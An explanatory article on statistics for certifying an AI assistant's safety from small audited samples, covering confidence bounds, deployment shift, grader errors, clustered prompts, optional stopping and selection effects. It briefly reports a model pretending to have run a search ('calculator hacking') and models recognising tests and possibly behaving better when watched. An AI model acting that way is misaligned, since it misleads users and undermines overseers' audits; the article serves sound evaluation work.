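# Certifying Safety from Small Audited Samples When Deployment Inputs Differ

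## What an audited sample can say about a system in use

Certifying safety from an audited sample means checking a limited number of a system's outputs and inferring how rarely the system will fail in use. Manufacturers use the same reasoning to accept batches of goods, and drug regulators use it to approve a medicine after a trial. The inference is vulnerable with AI systems because the inputs an auditor checks often differ, sometimes by a lot, from those users later send. Statisticians and computer scientists have worked out when the conclusion holds despite this difference and when no small sample could support it.

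An auditor picks 300 conversations from a chat assistant that is already in use, reads them and finds nothing harmful. The developer wants to say that fewer than 1% of next month's conversations will be harmful.

That inference could be wrong by chance. An assistant that does harm in one conversation in a hundred would pass all 300 independent checks about one time in twenty. (Statisticians commonly accept that much risk of error, so the developer just about meets the usual standard on this point; the next section derives the bound.) The inference could also fail because next month's users may ask for different things, or because whoever graded the 300 conversations missed some harmful ones. A tired reader can overlook a wrong dose, and an automated grader, usually a second AI model working from written instructions, misses some kinds of harm too.

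Reading more conversations reduces the error due to chance but doesn't close the other two gaps. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (Brown, Curtis and Goodwin, 2021) makes the same distinction for military systems: a larger test set reduces random fluctuation in the estimate, but if the set samples the inputs badly, the estimate remains biased in an unknown direction. *ASSERT* (2026), which describes a pipeline for auditing generative AI with simulated conversations, makes this point about its own results. More transcripts narrow the uncertainty about the rate under the test design, but a claim about deployment traffic needs a separate argument connecting the two.

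### The basic terms

Suppose the assistant gets only two kinds of request, recipes and questions about medicines. It gives harmful answers to 0.1% of the recipe requests and 4% of the medicine questions.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audited sample, of size n | The inputs whose outputs a person or a validated grader has checked for failure | 300 conversations, so n = 300 |
| Audit distribution P | The probabilities with which inputs arise in the audit | 90% recipes, 10% medicines |
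| Deployment distribution Q | The probabilities with which inputs arise in real use | 70% recipes, 30% medicines |
| Failure rate, R_P or R_Q | The probability that the system fails on a random input from P or from Q | R_P = 0.49%, R_Q = 1.27% |
| Independent sampling | Every input comes from the same distribution, and no draw affects another | A lottery among all logged conversations |
| Upper confidence bound | A value computed from the sample that lies below the true failure rate in at most a stated share of repeated audits, such as 5% | No failures in 300 checks gives about 0.99% |
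| Total variation distance | The largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event | 0.2, because medicine questions have probability 0.3 under Q and 0.1 under P |
| Covariate shift | Inputs change in frequency while the chance of failure on each given input stays the same | In flu season medicine questions triple, and the assistant answers each one as before |

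The two failure rates are weighted averages. Under P the rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 4% = 0.49%, and under Q it is 0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 4% = 1.27%. So "fewer than 1%" is true in the audit but false in use, although the assistant has not changed. An auditor who draws 300 conversations from P will see no failures a little under a quarter of the time, and will then report an upper confidence bound of 0.99%. That bound is correct for P but too low for next month's conversations.

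The 5% in the confidence bound refers to how often the bound would be wrong over many repetitions of the audit, and it holds only for the distribution that the auditor sampled. The bound also requires the samples to be independent. Thirty rewordings of each of ten requests make 300 conversations, but they carry much less information than 300 independent draws. *ASSERT* warns that the intervals may be too narrow when test cases are generated from a shared template.

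Failure is an event, so under covariate shift R_P and R_Q can differ by at most the total variation distance between P and Q. In the example, this bound is 20 percentage points and the actual difference is 0.78 points, so the bound is correct but little help in supporting a claim of a 1% failure rate.

### When the inputs change and when the behavior changes

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a failure rate is not a property of the model, because a different scoring rule or sampling protocol changes the number without any change in the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) provides an example. On difficult prompts, which OpenAI chose from real traffic because existing models were not yet handling them well, 17.8% of GPT-5.5's answers in the harassment category were unsafe. On conversations broadly representative of recent traffic, OpenAI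 estimated that about 0.056% of turns would be flagged for harassment. The first rate is roughly three hundred times the second. That ratio is imprecise, since OpenAI calls the method behind the smaller figure experimental and sometimes significantly biased, but no plausible correction would make the two rates similar. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that error rates on the hard prompts do not represent average traffic.

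Covariate shift is easier to handle because only the mix of inputs changes. The assistant's behavior on a given input can also differ between the audit and deployment. The developer might edit its standing instructions, or the auditor's test setup might not quite match the live product. Comparing audit inputs with deployment inputs cannot detect this difference in behavior.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how much each kind of change contributed to forecast error in one real setting. They took users' conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next answer. The share of bad answers was their forecast of the new model's failure rate after release. For GPT-5.4, they split the forecast error in two. They measured the effect of the test setup by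 rerunning GPT-5.4 on its own post-release conversations and comparing the result with its actual behavior in production. They measured the effect of the inputs by running GPT-5.4 on the old and new conversations in the same setup.

Their worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns and found 35.2. Most of that error came from the setup. They calculate that with a perfect setup, the largest remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

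This result is encouraging about changing inputs, but the old and new conversations came from successive versions of one product, and Williams and colleagues caution against reading it as robustness to a sudden change in what models can do. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a larger difference by replacing recent traffic with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their predictions were still accurate to within roughly a factor of three on average. But in the six failure categories most connected with tool use and multi-step tasks, which are rare in WildChat, the errors were about 37 times larger than in the rest.

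Whether a change counts as a change in inputs or in behavior depends partly on what the auditor records. If an assistant uses a search engine that starts returning different pages, the inputs have changed for an auditor who records the pages, but the behavior has changed for one who records only the user's message. Methods that assume covariate shift assume that the system's behavior stays the same given the inputs the auditor recorded.

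Models that can recognize a test make this a practical problem. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labeled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. Kaur accordingly requires that a pass reflect a real safety property of the system and not a learned ability to pass. If a model behaves better when it notices that it is being tested, the covariate shift assumption is false unless the audit record includes the cues that revealed the test.

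### Failures that the grader misses

The forecasting evidence does not establish whether the graders were right. Williams and colleagues used the same graders before and after release, and describe them as validated but possibly imperfect. If those graders cannot detect some kind of harm, it would be missing from both the forecast and the measured outcome, and the two would still agree.

If the grader's miss rate is known, its effect is easy to calculate. Suppose the grader catches six in ten harmful conversations, whatever the topic. Then 300 clean checks still put the rate of *detected* harm below 0.99%, but the rate of actual harm could be as high as 1.7%, so the checks don't support the developer's claim even if P and Q are identical. In practice, the miss rate is usually hard to measure because doing so takes a more trustworthy grader. Graders can also flag acceptable conversations as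 harmful. GPT-5.5 scored worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's hate category, and OpenAI traced this to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.

Collecting new data does not fix a bad grader. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes this point about AI judges, which may favor a system's style or reward it for exploiting the scoring rules. The paper recommends mechanical checks or human graders who do not know which system they are grading.

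### What "representative" means

Developers tend to answer worries about inputs with one word: the sample was representative. The word has several meanings, and they support different conclusions.

"Representative" can mean that the auditor drew the sample at random from the population. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace this idea through the early history of survey sampling. In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman applied the word to the *method* of sampling and gave up trying to define a representative sample. A random sample can still turn out lopsided, but the confidence bound already allows for that. Random sampling is valuable because it also works for features that nobody thought to record.

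"Representative" can also mean that the sample matches the population on chosen features, such as the shares of languages, topics and lengths. This works when those features predict what the auditor wants to measure. Chasalow and Levy repeat a textbook example in which one estimates the average length of people's right arms by picking people whose left arms are of average length. Topic probably doesn't predict harm as well as the length of one arm predicts the length of the other. A chemistry student and a would-be poisoner can send messages in the same language, on the same subject and of the same length. The auditor can't solve this by matching on everything, because there is no end to the features and their combinations.

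It can also mean that the audit distribution is close to the deployment distribution as a whole. One measure of this is total variation distance. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, discuss others, such as the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Closeness in total variation is a much stronger claim than a match on a few features, because it limits the difference in probability for every event, including those nobody has named. It is also harder to support. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) calls it impossible to demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown, which is right if "demonstrate" means to prove with certainty. But with enough inputs from real use, an auditor can show statistically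 that the two distributions are unlikely to be far apart.

Closeness here means closeness between P and Q, not between Q and the 300 conversations. Long conversations almost never recur word for word, so any 300 of them have almost no overlap with next month's, however well the auditor drew them.

Many AI datasets labelled "representative" aim for what Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard call coverage, which means including some examples of every relevant kind without trying to keep the proportions. They looked at 108 papers that introduced datasets at NeurIPS 2021, a large machine-learning conference, and found the coverage sense in 66 of them and the sense of a small sample that keeps the proportions in 15 (a paper could count under both). Coverage is a sensible goal for finding failures, but the raw share of failures in such a sample is not an estimate of R_Q. Estimating R_Q from the sample also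 requires knowing how common each kind is in real use.

### Two questions about the sample

Nobody can randomly sample next month's conversations, so the developer in the opening case has to argue from the conversations already available. The two ways to do this start from different questions.

An auditor can check whether the sample is close to deployment by comparing its inputs with deployment inputs, using statistical tests of closeness. The tests require inputs from real use but no grading, which is useful because grading is usually the expensive part.

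The other question is whether the conclusion would still hold if the sample were not close to real use. To answer it, the auditor writes down a plausible set, meaning the deployment distributions for which the claim is supposed to hold, and tries to show that the failure rate stays below 1% under all of them. The auditor can do this before launch, when there is no real use to compare with. But the auditor must assume something about how far use might drift, because every statistical finding breaks down if the distribution may shift arbitrarily, as Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann (2022) point out in *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference*.

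They call a conclusion internally valid if it is correct for the distribution that produced the data, and externally valid if it is correct for a different one, and they show in a simple case what the second costs. For the average of a normally distributed measurement with variance 1, they give the interval

sample mean ± (z/√n + √(2δ)),

where z is about 1.96 for 95% confidence and δ is the largest shift allowed, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (another measure of how far apart two distributions are). Take δ = 0.02. Going from 300 observations to 30,000 cuts the first term from 0.11 to 0.01, while the second stays at 0.2 forever.

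The size of the difference between audit and deployment inputs doesn't determine whether a safety claim still holds. If the assistant fails on 0.3% of recipe requests and 0.3% of medicine questions, the claim of "fewer than 1%" holds for any mix of the two, even one far from the audit's. But suppose 1% of next month's conversations concern a drug released last week, for which the assistant always gives the wrong dose, and the rest are distributed as in the audit. The total variation distance is only 0.01, and an auditor would expect to find about three such conversations in a sample of 300. Yet the failure rate rises from 0.49% to about 1.5%, above the claimed limit. This is why *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends using a monitor of incoming inputs to trigger reassessment, and never as proof that the old guarantee still holds.

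## Stating the safety claim and computing the sample size

Suppose for now that next month's conversations come from the same distribution as the audited ones, so R_P and R_Q equal the same number, p. The auditor then has to account only for sampling error, which takes little arithmetic, but deciding what p refers to takes more care.

### Writing a claim that an audit can test

A safety claim should be specific enough for an audit to contradict, which "the assistant is safe" is not. An example is "With 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of the conversations that users have with this version of the assistant in October contain medical advice that a pharmacist would call dangerous." This claim specifies the failure, the unit, the threshold, the confidence and the period of use. The developer should write the claim down before anyone reads the first conversation, because it is tempting to narrow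 the definition of "dangerous" after seeing a borderline case.

It is easy to choose the wrong unit for a safety claim. Suppose 0.2% of the assistant's replies are dangerous and each conversation has ten replies. If replies fail independently, about 2% of conversations contain a dangerous reply. If the dangerous replies are instead confined to a few conversations in which every reply is dangerous, only 0.2% of conversations contain one. An auditor who reads single replies can't tell these cases apart, so a claim about conversations needs an audit of whole conversations.

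Aircraft engineers already write claims in this form. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that they name a failure condition, judge how severe its effects would be, and set an upper limit on its average probability per flight or flight hour. For a minor condition, such as one that slightly adds to the crew's workload, the limit is one in 1,000 flight hours. Pai's example is a warning system in which a neural network looks for "No Entry" signs while a plane taxis. The safety assessment limits missed signs to 4 in 10,000 flights. Pai assumes that a plane meets two signs on an average flight and halves this figure to get a limit per sign. Pai then derives a limit per camera image, because the network judges single images and the system combines twelve of them before it decides. Like R_P and R_Q, Pai's failure probability depends on how often each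 input arises, so a complete claim has to describe the inputs it covers.

### The bound for a clean audit

If a conversation is harmful with probability p, it is harmless with probability 1 − p, and n independent conversations are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. The auditor needs n to be large enough that a system exactly at the threshold would rarely get through:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

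For p = 1% the right-hand side is 298.07, so the auditor needs 299 conversations. A system with a higher failure rate has an even smaller chance of passing. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so n is roughly 3/p. Conversely, n clean checks give an upper confidence bound on the failure rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Threshold | Clean checks needed at 95% confidence | Reading time at five minutes each |
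| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | 2.4 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 2,500 hours |

The required sample size doesn't depend on the amount of traffic. The same 299 checks support the 1% claim for an assistant with a hundred thousand conversations a month and for one with a billion. The threshold therefore has to be based on how much harm is tolerable, since 1% of a billion conversations is ten million harmful ones.

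The 95% isn't the probability that this particular assistant's failure rate is below 1%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, a paper on error bars for language-model tests, note that people commonly misread confidence intervals this way. Calculating that probability requires a prior, meaning a view of which failure rates were plausible before the audit. With a prior that treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, 300 clean checks give a bound of 0.990%, barely different from the 0.994% given by the formula above. The difference would be larger with a prior that strongly favored some rates over others.

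### When the audit finds failures

Suppose one of the 300 conversations is harmful. The observed rate is 0.33%, well below 1%, but the upper confidence bound is now 1.57%. It comes from the exact binomial bound, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. For k failures in n checks, the auditor finds the p at which k or fewer failures would occur just 5% of the time:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−i) = 0.05,

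where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. With k = 0 this is the zero-failure formula again. Two failures in 300 give 2.08%, and three give 2.56%.

Common statistical software computes the bound, but its default is usually a two-sided 95% interval, which allows 2.5% error at each end. After 300 clean checks, the upper end of that interval is 1.22%, while the one-sided 95% bound is 0.99%. The upper end of a two-sided 90% interval gives the one-sided 95% bound.

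The textbook alternative, the observed rate plus a multiple of its standard error, fails badly here. Bowyer and colleagues point out that with no failures the standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point and suggests certainty. One failure in 300 is arguably worse because the result looks reasonable. The one-sided normal bound is then 0.88%, and the developer would wrongly announce that the 1% claim had passed.

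Bowyer and colleagues don't recommend the exact bound either, because they find it wider than necessary. They prefer the Wilson score interval (a better approximation) or a Bayesian one. That advice suits a benchmark score better than a safety claim, because their simulations drew true rates evenly between 0 and 100%, and very few were near 1%. After 300 clean checks, the one-sided 95% Wilson bound is 0.89%. A system with a failure rate of 0.9% passes all 300 checks 6.6% of the time, so for that system the Wilson bound is too low more often than the 5% allowed. The exact bound is too low at most 5% of the time, whatever the true failure rate.

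### The chance that a good system passes

The zero-failure audit protects users from bad systems but also rejects many good ones. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.2%, one-fifth of the maximum the claim allows, passes a 299-item audit with probability 0.998^299, or about 55%. To pass 95% of the time, it would need a failure rate of about 0.017%, nearly sixty times lower than that maximum.

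The remedy is to plan a larger audit that allows some failures. All four designs below support the same claim, "fewer than 1% with 95% confidence".

| Failures allowed | Checks needed | Chance that a system failing 0.2% of the time passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | 87% |
| 3 | 773 | 93% |

A developer who is fairly confident in the system should probably pay for an audit based on one of the lower rows. The auditor has to choose the row before the audit starts.

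### Self-driving cars and rare failures

In the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to self-driving cars. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. Showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving fleet's death rate is no higher would take 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. For reported injuries, which occurred at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, the same fleet would need two months.

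These figures are lower bounds because they assume that no failures occur. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it is safer than human drivers if its true death rate is 20% lower than theirs. It would need about 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of showing this, and 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving, for an 80% chance. They concluded that developers could not establish safety before release by test-driving alone.

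Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service in several American cities, has since reported 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost exactly RAND's number. But most of those miles, driven over about a decade, came from carrying passengers, so they are evidence from deployment and don't show that a test before release is feasible. The miles were also not free of deaths. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road, and died after another car hit him and drove off.

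Whether that death is a failure depends on the claim. If the claim covers every fatal crash involving the vehicle, and this was the only one in all 271 million miles, the upper confidence bound is about 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles. If the claim covers only deaths that the Waymo car caused, and there were none, the bound is about 1.10, a hair above the human rate of 1.09. (Neither comparison is fair as it stands. The national rate includes motorcycles, trucks and every kind of road, and Waymo drives passenger cars in a few cities.)

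More common failures are much easier to measure. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or worse per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 0.21 in the same areas. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that needed only about 50 million miles to find 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

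### Graders that miss failures

Human drivers' records omit some failures, a problem that also affects audits. Waymo cites a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, and raises its human benchmark for injuries to allow for this. Waymo admits that it can't easily put a confidence interval on the 32%, and that underreporting may differ between cities. Seven years before the 32% estimate, RAND used an estimate of 25%.

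If a grader catches 80% of failures, a system with a 1% failure rate looks to the auditor like one with a 0.8% rate. The formula becomes (1 − 0.8 × 0.01)^n ≤ 0.05, and the requirement rises from 299 clean checks to 373. This increase is modest, but it assumes the auditor knows that the catch rate is 80%. If that figure comes from a test in which the grader caught 40 of 50 known failures, the lower 95% confidence bound on the catch rate is about 68%, and the requirement rises to about 440. The auditor now relies on two bounds, each of which can be wrong 5% of the time, so the combined risk of a false claim can be as high as 10%.

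False alarms can make a safe assistant look unsafe. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, a perfect assistant has only a 5% chance of getting through 299 checks without a flag. A person can correct these errors by re-reading the few conversations the grader flags, but this won't catch any failures the grader missed.

### Prompts that share a template

To produce 300 prompts quickly, an auditor may write 30 templates and fill in each one ten ways. Prompts from the same template, like rewordings of the same request, tend to succeed or fail together. The auditor can calculate how many independent draws the 300 prompts are equivalent to.

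Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposed a correction for such clusters, which Bowyer and colleagues set out. The usual variance of an average over N outcomes is σ²/N, where σ² is the variance of one outcome. The correction adds the products of deviations for every pair of outcomes in the same cluster, divided by N². Here there are 30 × 10 × 9 = 2,700 such pairs, counting each in both orders. If the correlation within a template is 0.3, each pair contributes 0.3σ² on average, so the variance is

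σ²/300 + 2,700 × 0.3σ²/300² = 3.7 × σ²/300.

The 300 prompts therefore count as 300/3.7, or about 81, checks. If the audit finds no failures, the bound is 3.6%, not the 0.99% that the auditor might have reported by counting all 300.

The figure of 81 is approximate because it is based on the variance of an average, not the probability of a clean audit. The exact bound depends on how failures cluster. For this correlation, the bound is highest, at about 3.1%, when most templates are sound and prompts from a few weak ones each fail about a third of the time. If all ten versions of a template always pass or fail together, the 300 prompts count as 30 and the bound is 9.5%.

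The auditor also can't estimate the correlation from an audit with no failures, because every deviation is zero and so is the correction. The auditor has to take the 0.3 from earlier audits that found failures, or write 300 different prompts so that it isn't needed. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals based on this correction missed the true rate too often anyway when the sample was small.

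### Stopping when the results look good

Suppose an auditor plans 299 checks and finds one failure. Because 473 checks with one failure would also support the claim, she reads 174 more. She finds a second failure and continues to 628 checks, then finds a third and continues to 773. Each of these four designs is valid if she chooses it beforehand. But moving from one to the next gives the system four chances to pass, and an assistant that fails exactly 1% of the time has about an 11% chance of passing at one of them, more than twice the stated 5%. *Cer-Eval* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that if an auditor keeps extending the sample without limit, the chance of at least one wrong conclusion approaches certainty.

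Re-auditing after each patch has the same effect. If a developer submits ten versions, each with a failure rate of at least 1%, and each gets a fresh 299-item audit, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 40%.

An auditor with a zero-failure plan can safely stop at the first failure, because stopping then can't help a bad system pass. If she wants several chances to declare success, the simplest fix is to divide the 5% risk among them. With four planned looks at 1.25% each, passing at the first look takes 437 checks with no failures. Other statistical bounds stay valid however often she looks, but they generally require some extra checks too.

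### Getting by with fewer human checks

*Cer-Eval* is a method for estimating a model's average score on a benchmark without running all of it. It builds in an allowance for repeated looks, and it chooses which question to test next:

1. It tests a small starting batch.
2. It divides the benchmark into groups in which it expects similar scores, assigning each untested question to the group of the most similar tested one.
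3. For each group it computes the average score, the variance and an interval, which it makes wide enough to allow for looking after every test.
4. It picks the group where one more test would shrink the overall uncertainty most, tests a random question from it, and returns to step 2.

The method stops when the combined interval, with groups weighted by size, is as narrow as the user asked. If the model gets nearly everything right in one group, a few questions there are enough. Wang and colleagues tried it with GPT-4o on three benchmarks. On MMLU (multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects) and MATH, it used 30% to 40% fewer questions than the full benchmark when they accepted an interval 1.5 times as wide, but only 5% to 10% fewer when the interval had to be as narrow as the full benchmark's. On AlpacaEval, which compares written answers with those of a reference model, it used about 10%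 fewer with the wider interval.

A developer certifying rare failures shouldn't expect those savings. *Cer-Eval* estimates the average to within a margin of error, and a claim of "fewer than 1%" needs a margin below one percentage point. Under its published formula, even a flawless system would need more than 13,000 checks to reach a margin of one point, compared with 299 for the zero-failure bound. *Cer-Eval* also assumes that the benchmark questions are a random sample of the task.

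Targeted sampling may help more with finding failures than with estimating how often they occur. *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation* (Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways to pick test cases for DistilBERT, a small language model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. With 200 checks on 50,000 reviews, simple random sampling found about 22 mistakes, while a scheme that sampled by the model's confidence found about 79. But the confidence-based scheme was among the least accurate at estimating the error rate, and simple random sampling was among the most accurate. DistilBERT is wrong on 11% of those reviews, though, and targeting can help more when failures are much rarer. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from the assurance company DNV, describes testing risky conditions more often and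 then weighting each result by how likely its conditions are in normal operation. It reports tighter bounds than ordinary sampling gave for a simulated cruise control and a simulated drone. Those bounds depend on the simulator and the assumed operating conditions being right.

The auditor can also have an automated grader mark everything and ask people to re-grade a small random part. Counting a failure as 1 and anything else as 0, the estimate is

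automated failure rate on all outputs + average of (human grade − automated grade) on the re-graded outputs.

Say the grader flags 0.5% of 30,000 conversations, and in 300 of them people find two harmful ones that it missed and one false alarm. The correction is (2 − 1)/300 = 0.33%, so the estimate is 0.83%. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The grader doesn't have to be good for the estimate to be right on average, but it has to be good for the method to save work. If a system fails 30% of the time and the grader disagrees with people on 10% of outputs, the auditor needs fewer than half as many human checks as without it. If the system fails 0.5% of the time and the grader disagrees on 1% of outputs, the simple estimate above is *noisier* than ignoring the grader altogether. (Refined versions give the automated grades less weight in such cases.)

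So for rare failures it matters a lot which outputs people read. If they read 300 random conversations that the grader passed and find no harm, they have shown only that fewer than 1% of such conversations contain a missed harm, which is about what they would have learned without a grader. If they instead measure the grader's catch rate, the automated grades become much more useful. Suppose the grader above, which caught 40 of 50 known failures, is run on 10,000 independent conversations and people confirm none of its flags as harmful. The bound on detectable harm is 0.03%, and dividing by 68%, the lower bound on the catch rate, gives about 0.044% for all harm, again with up to a 10% risk of error from using two bounds. This result depends on the 50 known failures being like the ones that occur in use. A kind of harm missing from those 50 could be much more common than 0.044% without the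 grader flagging it.

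## Drawing the sample from real use

The bounds in the last section hold if the audited conversations come from the same distribution as those in deployment. An auditor can ensure this by drawing the audit sample at random from real use.

Suppose the assistant had 100,000 conversations in October, and 1,000 of them, or 1%, were harmful. October is over, so those numbers can't change. If the auditor picks 299 conversations by lottery, the chance that she misses every harmful one is

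(99,000/100,000) × (98,999/99,999) × … × (98,702/99,702) ≈ 4.9%.

This calculation uses only the number of harmful conversations and the fact that every conversation had the same chance of selection. The result doesn't depend on how many types of request users made, or on whether half the harmful conversations came from one person. All the randomness comes from the lottery, so the auditor doesn't need a model of the inputs. P and Q are the same distribution because she drew the sample from the list that the claim is about.

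The result is slightly below the binomial figure because she can't draw the same conversation twice. The difference matters mainly when the list is short. If an assistant has only 200 conversations a month, she can't check 299, but checking 155 and finding none harmful is enough to show that fewer than 1% of the 200 were harmful.

### Running the audit

1. Define the period and the unit, such as all conversations that end in October.
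2. List the cases. If there are too many to store, decide on each one as it ends, keeping it with a fixed probability such as 0.4%.
3. Make the selection without looking at outcomes.
4. Check every selected case, and count any that the grader can't decide as a failure.
5. Compute the upper confidence bound from the number of checks and failures.
6. Draw a new sample for the next period.

The third step is easy to get wrong, because a sample of real traffic looks representative even when someone chose it for its outcomes. The hard prompts that OpenAI picked from real traffic are an example. Williams and colleagues compared forecasts from these prompts with forecasts from randomly drawn conversations. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, the rate of answers that helped with violent wrongdoing fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. The random draw correctly predicted a decrease, but the unsafe share on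 the hard prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%. In the 13 comparisons where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the random draw predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the hard prompts 7 times.

### A guarantee for one window

*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) uses random audits to check the safety of electricity grids. Grid operators need to know whether the network would cope with the loss of any single line. A full power-flow calculation checks one outage, but repeating it for every line after every control action takes too long. So operators use a quick approximation to score each outage for danger, and skip the full calculation for those with low scores. The approximation can fail badly in unfamiliar conditions. On a test network with 1,354 nodes, 33.5% of the outages it labeled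 safe would have overloaded a line.

Manoharan keeps the quick scores but adds an audit in each window, which is normally a single control decision:

1. The program scores every outage.
2. It draws a random sample of outages, ignoring the scores, and runs the full calculation on them.
3. It takes a group of the lowest-scoring outages and asks whether the audited ones among them support the claim that at most 15% of the group would cause an overload, with 90% confidence. If they do, it widens the group to the next score and asks again. It stops at the first "no".
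4. It runs the full calculation on everything outside the last group that passed, and skips the unaudited outages inside it.

The first group has to contain at least 15 audited outages, because even a clean audit of fewer couldn't support a 15% claim. The third step is valid, unlike the method of the auditor in the last section who kept extending her sample until it passed, because the scores fix the order of the groups in advance and the program stops at the first failure. The program can certify a bad group only if the first bad group in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 10%. In the experiments, Manoharan also let the program choose among eight audit sizes after seeing outcomes. Each size then gets an eighth of the allowed error, which raises the minimum from 15 audited outages to 27.

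The 15% limit applies to the whole group, including the audited outages. If the audit covered a fifth of the group and found no overloads, all the dangerous outages could be in the remaining four-fifths, where they could make up as much as 15%/0.8, or about 19%.

On the 1,354-node network, this method ran 47% of the full calculations, and only 1.1% of the outages it skipped were dangerous. With a threshold that Manoharan had calibrated on past data, 67.1% of the skipped outages were dangerous. The quality of the quick scores affects how many full calculations the method runs, but not its guarantee. On a 300-node network, a new controller that did not account for the risk of losing a line raised the share of dangerous outages from 30% to 61%. In response, the method ran 84% of the full calculations, and 4.3% of the outages it skipped were dangerous.

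The guarantee holds under any distribution because Manoharan's proof treats the outages in a window as given and the auditor's draw as the only source of chance. For the same reason, it doesn't extend to the next window. The draw gives no information about outages that weren't on the list, and the 67.1% is an example of what can happen when an operator relies on old outcomes anyway. A clean October audit therefore certifies the chat assistant only for October. To make the claim it wanted about next month, the developer must either assume that use and behavior will change little or wait and audit next month too.

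The simplest method Manoharan gives for covering several windows at once is to divide the allowed error among them. To have 95% confidence that twelve monthly claims of "fewer than 1%" are all true, a developer needs 546 clean checks a month, compared with 299 for a single claim.

### Selection after the audit

A random sample can still mislead an auditor who draws it from the wrong stage of the process. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, show this with models that engineers use to predict how well a design will perform, so that they don't have to test every design. In one task, each design was a group of settings for a medical classifier. Ma and Zhao trained two models in the same way and counted a failure whenever a model overrated a design by more than a set tolerance. The models' failure rates on randomly chosen designs were 0.247 and 0.252.

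In practice, an engineer would have the model score many designs and take the highest-scoring one. When Ma and Zhao simulated this with pools of 1,000 designs, the failure rate of the chosen design was 0.000 for the first model and 1.000 for the second.

Both results are possible because picking the highest score doesn't sample a model's errors evenly. The engineer never picks the designs a model overrates if they still get middling scores, but picks one nearly every time if they get the top scores. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, so no number of checks on random designs would have told the two models apart.

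If a random output fails with probability p and the system selects one output from N independent ones, the failure rate after selection can be as high as 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 1% and N = 100, it can reach 63%. To guarantee a failure rate below 1% after selection, an auditor who checks random outputs would have to show that p is below about 0.01%, which takes about 30,000 checks without a failure. Ma and Zhao instead repeat the whole procedure in the audit by drawing a pool, letting the model choose, and checking only the chosen output. About 300 rounds without a failure then support the 1% claim.

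Chat assistants can have a selection step too. Suppose the assistant writes 16 drafts and sends the one that a second model rates highest. If 0.5% of drafts are harmful, the share of harmful replies could be anywhere from almost zero to 7.7%, depending on how the second model rates harmful drafts. The auditor should therefore sample the replies that users receive, after every filter and ranking step. Users also select replies when they keep pressing "regenerate" until the assistant gives dangerous instructions. They end up with the assistant's worst answer, so a claim about such users has to count the whole session as one case.

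Ma and Zhao call a passed audit a license, which lapses when the developer retrains the model or the inputs drift. Renewing it can take only a small audit. They took models that predict how well neural networks classify one set of images, then changed the images. In all 24 cases, a new audit of 120 checks gave a guarantee that held for the new images.

### Testing a new model on old conversations

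A new model has no live traffic to sample before release, so Williams and colleagues replay its predecessor's conversations, cutting each one off at a randomly chosen user message and having the new model write the next reply. Because the draw is random, the usual bounds apply to these replies, but only for the old model's conversations and only if the test setup matches the product.

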